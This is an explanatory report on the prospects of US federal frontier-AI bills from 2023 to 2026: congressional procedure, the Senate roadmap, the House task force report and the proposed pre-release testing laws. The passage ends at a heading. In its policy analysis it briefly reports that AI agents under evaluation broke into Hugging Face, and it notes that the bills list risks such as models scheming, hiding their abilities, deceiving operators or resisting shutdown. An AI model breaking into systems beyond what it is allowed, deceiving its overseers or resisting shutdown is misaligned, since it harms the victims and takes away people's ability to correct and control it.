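# How ready are the US federal frontier AI bills of 2023–2026 to pass after a serious AI incident?

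## How a federal AI bill becomes law, and what makes one ready

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the bills in Congress that would regulate them use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation (usually 10^26 operations) above which they apply. The duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train these models. Members of Congress have introduced many of these bills since 2023, but none that dealt with frontier safety in general had become law by early December 2026.

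Some of the bills would have a federal agency test every frontier model before release, while others would make developers publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and report incidents. Others would keep testing voluntary and have the government write standards, would let injured people sue, or would give a company or a cabinet secretary the means to switch a model off.

Public pressure for some kind of law grew during 2026, a year of break-ins by AI agents. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (18 November 2026), cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Whether that pressure could produce a law soon after a serious incident depends a good deal on congressional procedure.

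### From introduction to signature

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how a bill usually becomes law. Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, which gets a number beginning H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate and then goes to the committee that handles its subject. The Senate almost always sends a bill to a single committee, but the Speaker of the House can send parts of a bill to several. The Speaker did this with the FRONTIER Act, a bill on safety plans and audits. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Each committee works only on its own portion, so both chairs have a say in when the bill moves.

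Most bills never leave committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and the chair chooses which ones to consider. The chair may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and interest groups comment, but a bill can advance without one. The main step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill, which means recommending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win the vote, so a scheduled markup is a sign that a majority of the committee supports the bill.

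A reported bill joins a calendar of measures eligible for a floor vote, where it may sit until the Congress ends. In the House, the majority leadership decides what comes up. For contested bills it uses the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four. The committee proposes a special rule that sets the time for debate and the amendments allowed. If the House adopts the rule, a simple majority can then pass the bill. Senate leaders have no such tool and need either a vote to take the bill up or the consent of every senator.

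Both chambers must pass the same text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first one's text unchanged. Otherwise the two trade amended versions, or appoint members to a conference committee, whose compromise each chamber can accept or reject but cannot amend. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does nothing, it becomes law, except in some cases where Congress has adjourned. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and attempts rarely succeed.

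An energy permitting law went through some of these steps and skipped others in late 2026. Senators unveiled the nearly 500-page Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in September and voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November. Despite that margin, a standoff followed when two Oregon Democrats, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, withheld consent to a timetable for amendments, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on 19 November. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, complained that members had to vote on it without the usual hearings and markups, according to Neenan's *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (2026). The House passed it 249–176 on 1 December by accepting a Senate amendment to a House bill, H.R. 2347 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *House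 Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy*, 2026), so the two chambers needed no conference. The president signed it on 3 December.

The bill went from the November vote to signature in 24 days, even though it was complicated and had loud opponents. But lengthy Senate negotiations came first, and there was no emergency to speed it up.

### The 60-vote threshold in late 2026

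Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can hold up a bill indefinitely (a filibuster) unless three-fifths of the Senate votes to limit debate, a step called cloture. At least sixteen senators must sign a cloture motion, and the vote comes two session days later. If it succeeds, up to 30 hours of further consideration follow, and final passage then takes only a simple majority. The Senate often needs 60 votes earlier as well, just to take the bill up.

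*Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) reported on 1 December that the filibuster would still be in place when the new Congress begins. Senate Democrats had that day re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish it. Donald Trump spent much of the year pressing Senate Republicans to do so, but their leader, John Thune, repeatedly answered that he lacked the votes. The exceptions to the filibuster cover most nominations and budget reconciliation bills, which deal with spending and taxes and can pass with 51 votes. Safety duties for AI developers would be hard to fit into a reconciliation bill.

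One pending proposal would make a bipartisan AI bill easier to pass. Merkley and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, released a package in October that would let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority and cut the 30 hours after cloture to 12. The change needs 67 votes, and as of early December its sponsors were still seeking a vote.

Neither party can reach 60 Senate votes alone. Republicans hold 53 seats until January and need seven Democrats. Democrats, who gained nine seats in November, will then hold 56 and need four Republicans. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and an Associated Press report carried by WFTV in November 2026 describes him as repeatedly maintaining that AI needs little regulation. It also quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, as hoping for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

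### Faster routes

A senator can ask for unanimous consent to take up or pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks the request. Often the leader learns of an objection in advance and never makes the request. Such an objection is called a hold. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent on 16 September 2026 for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a shutdown switch in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, objected that the mandate was open-ended and might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the question, and Kennedy rejected it as another delay.

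The House can pass a bill under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting, or 290 if all 435 members vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025) calls it the most commonly used way to bring measures to the House floor. The two-thirds requirement would be hard for AI bills to meet. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in January, so with full attendance a bill would need about 30 Republican votes even if every Democrat voted yes.

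The third way is to attach the measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes almost every year. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 15 October 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027. Negotiators were writing the final text in November. A government funding bill is another opportunity, since current funding runs out on 11 December.

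Attaching a measure to a larger bill spares it a separate floor vote but leaves the decision to a few negotiators. Both versions of the defense bill would let the military repair more of its own equipment, but in November the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, doubted that major right-to-repair reforms would survive (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). Limits on selling AI chips to China have better prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both favor adding them. The language comes from four bills about chips, none of which would regulate how developers train or release models.

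### When a Congress ends

A Congress lasts two years, and a bill can become law only in the Congress in which it was introduced. The 118th Congress ran from 3 January 2023 to 3 January 2025, and every AI bill it left unfinished lapsed that day. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the 120th, but the bill gets a new number and a new referral, and any earlier markup or floor vote no longer counts.

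The calendar also gives the president more power during the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If a bill reaches him after about 22 December, which is ten days before 3 January excluding Sundays, and Congress has adjourned, he may be able to kill it by not signing it.

### Six tests of readiness

Readiness means how close Congress is to passing a bill, and an agency to applying it, soon after an incident. Congress can act within weeks. George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Six things matter most for an AI bill's readiness.

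1. Complete text. The bill needs definitions, duties, penalties and a start date in statutory language. A framework or outline, such as those that Senators Mark Warner and Maria Cantwell have put out, does not qualify. A bill under revision qualifies in part. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democrat, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

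2. Committee history. A bill does best here if a committee has marked it up and reported it in the current Congress. A favorable vote in an earlier Congress counts for something, because members have already worked through the objections. As of 9 September 2026 LegiScan showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral. The permitting law got through the House without a markup of its final text, so this test is not a strict requirement.

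3. Cross-party sponsors. Sixty votes in the Senate and two-thirds in the House both call for members of the two parties, and the sponsor list is the earliest evidence of them. Three Republicans and three Democrats put their names to the FRONTIER Act at the start, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors by mid-November. Even so, a long list is weak evidence of how a whole party would vote.

4. An agency able to start. Some bills give the work to an existing office such as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. Others depend on an agency that Congress would first have to create and staff. A law can pass in weeks and still have no effect for a year if nobody is in place to write its rules or read the reports it requires.

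5. No organized opponent able to block it. Almost every AI bill has opponents, and what matters is whether they hold a position from which they can stop it. On unanimous consent one senator is enough, on cloture 41, on suspension a little over a third of the House. A committee chair can decline to schedule the bill and the president can veto it. A company that dislikes a bill has to work through one of these people.

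6. Fit to the incident. The bill should cover the developer, the model and the kind of harm that the public has just seen. A bill about weapons would do little after a break-in by AI agents, and one with a high compute threshold might miss a smaller model altogether. Unlike the other five, this test has no answer until the incident happens, and a bill can look well prepared for years and then turn out to address the wrong event.

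How much each test matters depends on the route a bill takes. A measure attached to the defense bill can skip a committee vote if its text is finished when the negotiators want it, but under unanimous consent a single determined opponent can block a bill however well it does on the other tests. The tests measure only how likely a bill is to pass and take effect promptly, so a weak bill may score well because it requires little of anyone.

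### The bills

The 118th Congress bills in the table below have lapsed, and the others will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first. For the AI Agent Accountability Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, the table gives the date of Crowell & Moring's survey, which lists both as current proposals.

| Bill | Number or chamber | Lead sponsors | Date | Core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | S. 4178 (118th) | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | April 2024 | Federal standards and voluntary testing |
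| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | H.R. 9497 (118th) | Obernolte (R) | September 2024 | Permanent federal AI testing center |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Mandatory federal testing before release |
| AI LEAD Act | S. 2937 | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | September 2025 | Product liability for AI developers |
| FRONTIER Act | H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | 23 July 2026 | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |
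| AI Emergency Button Act | Senate | Kennedy (R) | September 2026 | Developers must install shutdown switches |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senate and House | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | September 2026 | Superintelligence ban and development pause |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | by 18 November 2026 | Lawsuits over hacking by agents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House | Lieu (D) | by 18 November 2026 | Homeland Security can order shutdowns |

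## What the Senate roadmap and the House task force report supply

Between the summer of 2023 and December 2024, two bipartisan groups in Congress drew up lists of what AI legislation might contain. Four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024, and a House task force of 24 members published a much longer report in December. Neither group was a committee, so neither could mark up a bill or send one to the floor. Agreeing in advance on what a law needs to cover should let Congress move faster after an incident, and the lists do seem to have helped members choose topics. But they leave open which developers a law would bind and what an agency could order them to do, and those questions were still holding up negotiations in the autumn of 2026.

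### The Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote the roadmap. Its members were Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They held briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified, and that autumn ran nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. The 31-page roadmap came out on 15 May 2024 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024).

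The Senate roadmap contains over 80 unnumbered recommendations, by the count of Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Most address Senate committees and begin with "encourages", so their strength depends on the next verb. In about ten places the senators ask committees to "develop legislation", on subjects including retraining workers, AI in critical infrastructure, child sexual abuse material and the trade in fentanyl. Elsewhere they ask committees only to "consider", "explore", "investigate" or "review". On liability, for example, committees should "consider whether there is a need for additional standards".

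The part on frontier-model risk is about a page long and mostly uses the weaker language. Only one of its six items for committees is a request for legislation, and it concerns research and development. The senators urge companies to test their systems and to hold back any that "cannot meet industry standards", but they propose no consequence for a company that releases one anyway. They ask committees for "an analytical framework" to decide when the government should require testing before release, which leaves open whether it ever should. The closest the roadmap comes to incident reporting is an invitation to committees to "explore whether there is a need" for a center where companies and the government would share warnings about AI risks.

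The Senate roadmap is also vague about which models a law should cover. Experts at the forums had proposed defining them by computing power, number of parameters or how people use them. The senators preferred to focus on capabilities but set no measure, and suggested that committees look for "proxy metrics" where tests fall short. They proposed nothing on overriding state law, which later became one of the main disputes. By January 2026 Young was calling for a federal standard that might leave room for narrow state laws such as those on deepfakes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026).

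The roadmap is most specific about funding. The senators wanted non-defense spending on AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year. They also sought money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, and its AI Safety Institute, but gave no figure for either.

Some items in the roadmap already had bill text. The senators called for passing the CREATE AI Act, which would set up a shared national research resource for AI, and praised the prize competitions in the Future of AI Innovation Act. Young reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026 as S. 3952, with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, as cosponsor. Sen. Todd Young's office (2026) says the bill includes the prizes, voluntary standards and a role for CAISI. This is the clearest link between the roadmap and a current bill,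 although the original bill predates the roadmap.

### The argument over the closed forums

The senators held the forums in private, and critics objected that the public could not hear what company leaders were telling the people who would regulate them. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, both complained about the first forum. They had some grounds, since 16 of its 31 participants, counting Bill Gates, came from technology companies, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Other critics complained that the roadmap lacked specific calls to action and legislative proposals, as Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) recall in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*.

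In the roadmap, the four senators defend the private forums. They argue that AI does not fall under any single committee and that the forums added to public hearings without replacing them. Privacy was meant to let experts challenge one another candidly. Every senator could attend, and the appendix names all the participants and links to their written statements. The later forums drew on a wider range of people, and the one on the workforce included leaders of unions for nurses, communications workers and hotel staff.

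This is a fair answer to criticism of the guest list, at least for the series as a whole. It is a weaker answer to criticism of the secrecy, because the written statements are public but the exchanges are not. A hearing leaves a transcript that staff can use years later, when the senators who attended may have left.

### The House task force report

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 12 members from each party to the House task force. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, served as chair and co-chair. The members sat on 20 House committees and met more than 100 experts, according to Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, and Claims Journal (2024). The task force published its report on 17 December 2024 and then disbanded. The 118th Congress had only a few legislative days left, according to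 NOTUS in *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, so any bill based on the report would have to wait for the next Congress.

Summaries agree that the House task force report has 66 findings but differ on the number of recommendations. Kudrin and colleagues count 85 in 273 pages, while Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, count 89 in 253 pages. More than one version probably circulated.

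The House task force report has fifteen chapters, including one on agriculture and one on small business, but none on frontier models or catastrophic risk. Kudrin and colleagues go through it chapter by chapter, and the closest recommendation they describe is to promote research on evaluating AI and standardize evaluation methods. They mention no proposal to make developers test models before release or report incidents. The task force members did not find restrictions justified on models whose weights anyone can download and run, though they left room for restrictions later. They looked mainly to existing agencies, such as NIST for technical support, and wanted each industry's regulators to have enough staff and expertise to deal with AI.

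The House members went further than the senators on state law. They described several ways for Congress to override it, including uniform national rules, a temporary ban on state action, and federal minimums or maximums, but recommended only that Congress commission a study. Claims Journal quotes them as acknowledging that many significant issues "were not fully explored", including antitrust and international cooperation.

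In the 119th Congress, Obernolte and Lieu introduced a bill to carry out many of the House task force report's recommendations. According to Lieu's office, the bill covers standards and evaluation, research, the government's own use of AI, workers, education and AI-enabled crime. That list includes no duties for frontier developers.

On 23 July 2026, the task force's co-chairs introduced separate frontier AI bills, each with a partner from the other party. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act relies on safety plans and outside audits, though it would also let the commerce secretary restrict a developer in an emergency. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The co-chairs had agreed on a long list of recommendations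 after ten months of joint work, but none of them, as Kudrin and colleagues describe them, favors one design over the other.

### Later lists

More lists followed from both parties. In September 2025 Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chair, released a broad plan and one draft bill, which would create a "sandbox" for AI innovation (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025). In December Trump signed an order that aimed to override state AI laws and called for a legislative recommendation to Congress. The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said it "lacks significant substance" (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework*, 2026).

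Warner released his own package on 21 July 2026, during a re-election campaign in which he had made AI a leading issue. It combines six new bills with planned legislation and older measures, according to PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda*, and ranges from data centers to doctoral programs. The Secure AI Development Act covers frontier models. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, includes a one-page summary of the act. It describes mandatory testing before release, led by the National Security Agency, the military's electronic intelligence service, along with a public registry of frontier models and a public database to which companies would voluntarily report incidents. Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* records that Warner introduced the testing bill the same day, so at least this part of the package is more than an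 outline.

Cantwell published six principles for governing frontier AI on 7 October 2026. Under them, NIST would write enforceable standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers would have to report dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and loss of control over autonomous agents. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that she also wants a hotline to China for serious AI incidents, modeled on the Soviet-era red phone.

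Cantwell's framework has no legislative text. A committee aide told Roll Call that it might become more than one bill and that enforcement was still to be worked out (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). For now, it can be read as proposing quite different laws. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, welcomed the role for NIST because NIST's guidance is usually voluntary, but regretted that Cantwell had not dealt with the patchwork of state laws. Cantwell's own release calls for enforceable standards and an audit that a model must pass. MeriTalk noted before the midterms that she could return as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats took the Senate. They will hold 56 seats from January, and if she becomes chair, her reading of the framework will matter more than Cato's.

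| List | Testing before release | Incident reports | Lead agency | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | Study when to require it | Explore an information-sharing center | None chosen; more money for NIST | No item |
| House report, December 2024 | Standardize evaluation methods | None in Kudrin and colleagues' account | Existing agencies | Options for overriding it; a study |
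| Warner, July 2026 | Mandatory | Voluntary database | National Security Agency | No item |
| Cantwell, October 2026 | Mandatory independent audit | Mandatory | NIST | No item |

### Whether the lists speed up a law

The best test of the lists so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Warner introduced his testing bill that day, and Obernolte and Lieu introduced theirs two days later. Such bills take more than a week to write, so the sponsors had probably started before the news broke. This is the strongest evidence that the lists were useful, or at least that members and their staff gained useful knowledge while compiling them. Still, the sponsors had to settle the specifics themselves. For example, the FRONTIER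 Act sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026), while the roadmap includes no penalties for developers.

The Senate roadmap was already two years old and seems to have saved little time in the negotiations, which John Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar led. None of them had written the roadmap, and WLRN describes their project as a revival of an earlier AI safety bill. In mid-September, two months after the break-in, they were still debating a duty on developers to take reasonable steps against harm. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Ya Libnan, 2026). The negotiators were also discussing what part the courts should play if the government wanted to block a model, and whether to bar states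 from enforcing some of their own laws. The roadmap would not have helped much with these questions, because it leaves committees to consider whether new standards of legal responsibility for harm are needed and contains nothing on court orders or state law.

The lists may have been more useful where they agree. Both 2024 documents and Cantwell's framework give NIST a part in testing or standards. On 9 September 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Members of both parties could easily accept giving NIST that job, partly because guidelines are not binding.

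ARI, an advocacy group that wants strong federal rules, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that "principles alone seldom make for useful legislative text". One narrower framework, limited to extreme risks, did lead to a bill. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published it (Sen. Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*) and later sponsored the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which lapsed with the 118th Congress. The framework's single subject probably made it easier to turn into a bill than a roadmap with more than 80 items.

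## Mandatory federal testing before release

Two Senate bills call for the federal government to examine frontier models before public release. The first, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of December 2024, grew out of Romney's framework. It would have let a Commerce Department official ban the release of a dangerous model, though the official could also have chosen not to review the model at all. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the second, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require every developer of a very large model to take part in federal testing, but would not give anyone the power to block a model that performs badly.

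### The sponsors' case

Hawley and Blumenthal distrust the companies. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Blumenthal says developers have rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. He wants a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Hawley says Congress and the public know too little about the risks. In September 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents, the two senators told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

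The sponsors of the 2024 bill justified it on national security grounds. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, warns that terrorists or hostile states could use future models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The bill's findings cite testimony from a 2023 Senate hearing that the government may lack the legal authority to respond adequately to such models.

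One argument for having the government do the testing is that judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires knowing which information is dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. Gottheimer made a similar point in November 2026, saying that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

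Testing before release also catches problems while the developer still controls every copy of the model. This matters most for open models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and nobody can recall them afterwards. Both bills count an open release as deployment. Requiring everyone to test would also protect careful companies, which now risk falling behind rivals if they hold a model back for more tests.

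The main alternative in 2026 was a voluntary system. On 2 June, Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. In August, five Senate Democrats led by Kirsten Gillibrand criticized how the system was working. Her office's press release, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), calls the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard". In their letter, which her office published as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the senators argue that a predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

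The Democrats' argument may be the most persuasive one for companies. The government already examines some models before release, under rules that developers find hard to predict. A well-drafted statute would tell developers what officials will examine and how long the review will take. The two Senate bills differ a good deal on both points.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Romney introduced the bill, S. 5616, on 19 December 2024 with the framework's three other authors and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. No committee amended it, so the only official version is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

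**Which models.** The bill would have covered a model if it met three conditions:

- Its training used more than 10^26 operations.
- It was general-purpose, or its designers built it to produce output about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
- People in the United States could use it.

The sponsors described the covered models as "still yet to be developed", so by their account the bill would not have applied to anyone at first. The third condition fits badly with a review before release, because nobody outside the company can use a model at that stage. A court would probably have read the condition to include models that a developer was about to offer, but the drafters should have said so. The commerce secretary would have recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could have adopted them.

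The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a new Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would have helped it compete for technical staff. The bill authorized $50 million, but a separate spending law would have had to provide the money.

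The bill would have required developers to follow federal standards for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and for protecting model weights from theft, and to report to the office on how they did both. It limited the red-teaming standards to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and barred the office from requiring tests for anything else. A model that deceived its operators or resisted shutdown would have been outside the office's remit unless the behavior fell under one of those five risks.

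The bill would also have regulated suppliers of computing power. Owners of very large data centers would have had to report where the centers were and who owned them. The cutoff was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, with fast connections between the machines. At full speed, a center at the cutoff would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing would have had to check their foreign customers and record their names, their beneficial owners and where they would use the product. They would also have had to flag customers or deals that looked like a national security risk.

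Before release, the developer would have run what the sponsors called a "take-home test", designed by the office. The test would have compared what a person could do with the model to what they could do without any covered frontier model. A developer could therefore not have defended a dangerous model by showing that a rival's was just as helpful.

The developer would then have submitted the results with written notice that it intended to release the model. The under secretary could then have opened a review and would have had 90 days to finish it. If the review found that the developer had not done enough about one of the five risks, the under secretary could have prohibited release, with an explanation. The developer could then have asked for a second review, also limited to 90 days, or appealed to the commerce secretary, who would have had 90 days to answer.

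The sponsors compared this process to the work of CFIUS, the interagency committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. They also promised a "presumption of approval". The text doesn't use that phrase, but it works roughly that way, because a developer could release a model unless an official acted to stop it. The text may even be weaker than the sponsors intended, because it doesn't require the developer to wait during a review. The 90-day limit therefore binds only the office. The secretary could have closed this gap with regulations on timing.

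**Penalties.** Breaking any of the bill's rules would have cost a company up to $1 million a day. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. The attorney general could also have gone to federal court to enforce the act.

**Outcome.** The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Romney introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* records no further action. The bill lapsed 15 days later, and Romney retired. ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* had called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress", but nobody seems to have reintroduced it. The entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, now lists it as defunct.

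### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), is much shorter and has a different aim. Its testing is meant to give Congress the evidence it needs to decide on federal oversight later.

**Which models.** The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the system is not general-purpose or Americans cannot use it. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution has to go through the same process as a bill, so the threshold would probably stay the same.

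The training-computation threshold is one of the weaker parts of the bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better algorithms can make a model far more capable without a matching increase in training computation. Some dangerous models could then fall below the threshold, and the secretary could not change it without a joint resolution of Congress. But that requirement also stops a secretary from lowering the threshold to cover thousands of smaller developers or raising it to exempt a favored company.

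**What developers must do.** Developers would have to take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Energy Department, which the department would have 90 days to set up. On request they would hand over whatever materials the program needs, which could include:

- the system's code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- details of its architecture and training.

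The 2024 bill let officials ask for extra material during a review, but it relied mainly on test results from the developer. S. 2938 would let the government run the model itself.

The bill sets no start date for this duty, so it would apply on enactment. For up to 90 days, developers would have to join a program that did not yet exist. The department could presumably treat them as compliant in the meantime, but the bill does not settle this, so a company planning a release in that period could not be sure it was complying.

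**What the program would do.** The department would run classified tests, including attacks by red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors", and bring in independent assessors where feasible. The tests would measure the likelihood of what the bill calls adverse AI incidents, which include loss of control, an adversary using a system as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" such as a system hiding its true abilities, and serious harm to civil liberties, competition or labor markets. This list is much longer than the five risks in Romney's bill. It is also loose, since loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover minor errors such as a chatbot answering in French when asked for English.

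**Ban and fine.** Nobody could release a covered system commercially, whether as an open model or otherwise, without taking part in the program and supplying what the secretary asked for. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A developer that refused to take part would owe it even if it never released the system. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or how a company could contest it.

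Within 360 days the secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The plan would also cover ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing, and whether a new agency is needed. The secretary would update the plan every year. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

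### What a bad test result would lead to

The bill's text contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, though some press accounts made the bill sound stricter. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), for example, reported that developers could not release a model until it met "required safety criteria".

If the department found that a model gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, it would have to send the developer a formal report identifying the risks and any safety measures. It could also recommend ways to contain the model and use the result in its plan for Congress. But the bill sets no pass mark and gives the secretary no power to refuse release after a bad result. A developer that had taken part in the program and handed over everything the secretary requested could release the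 model the next day without breaking this law. Other laws might apply, and few companies would want to explain such a decision after an attack.

The bill also lacks two things that would be useful after an incident, a reporting requirement and funding. It defines adverse AI incidents at length but uses the term only to tell the program what to test for, so the bill would not require a developer whose model caused one to report it. The Energy Department has national laboratories with powerful computers and staff who work on nuclear weapons, but it would have to start the program within 90 days using its existing budget.

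The bill probably leaves out the power to refuse release on purpose. Its stated purpose is to inform later legislation, and a sponsor who wants Republican votes has good reason to put off the argument over whether the government should be able to block releases. The lack of a duty to report incidents is harder to defend, because reporting would burden companies little and would give Congress the kind of evidence the bill is meant to collect.

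### Whether it is licensing in disguise

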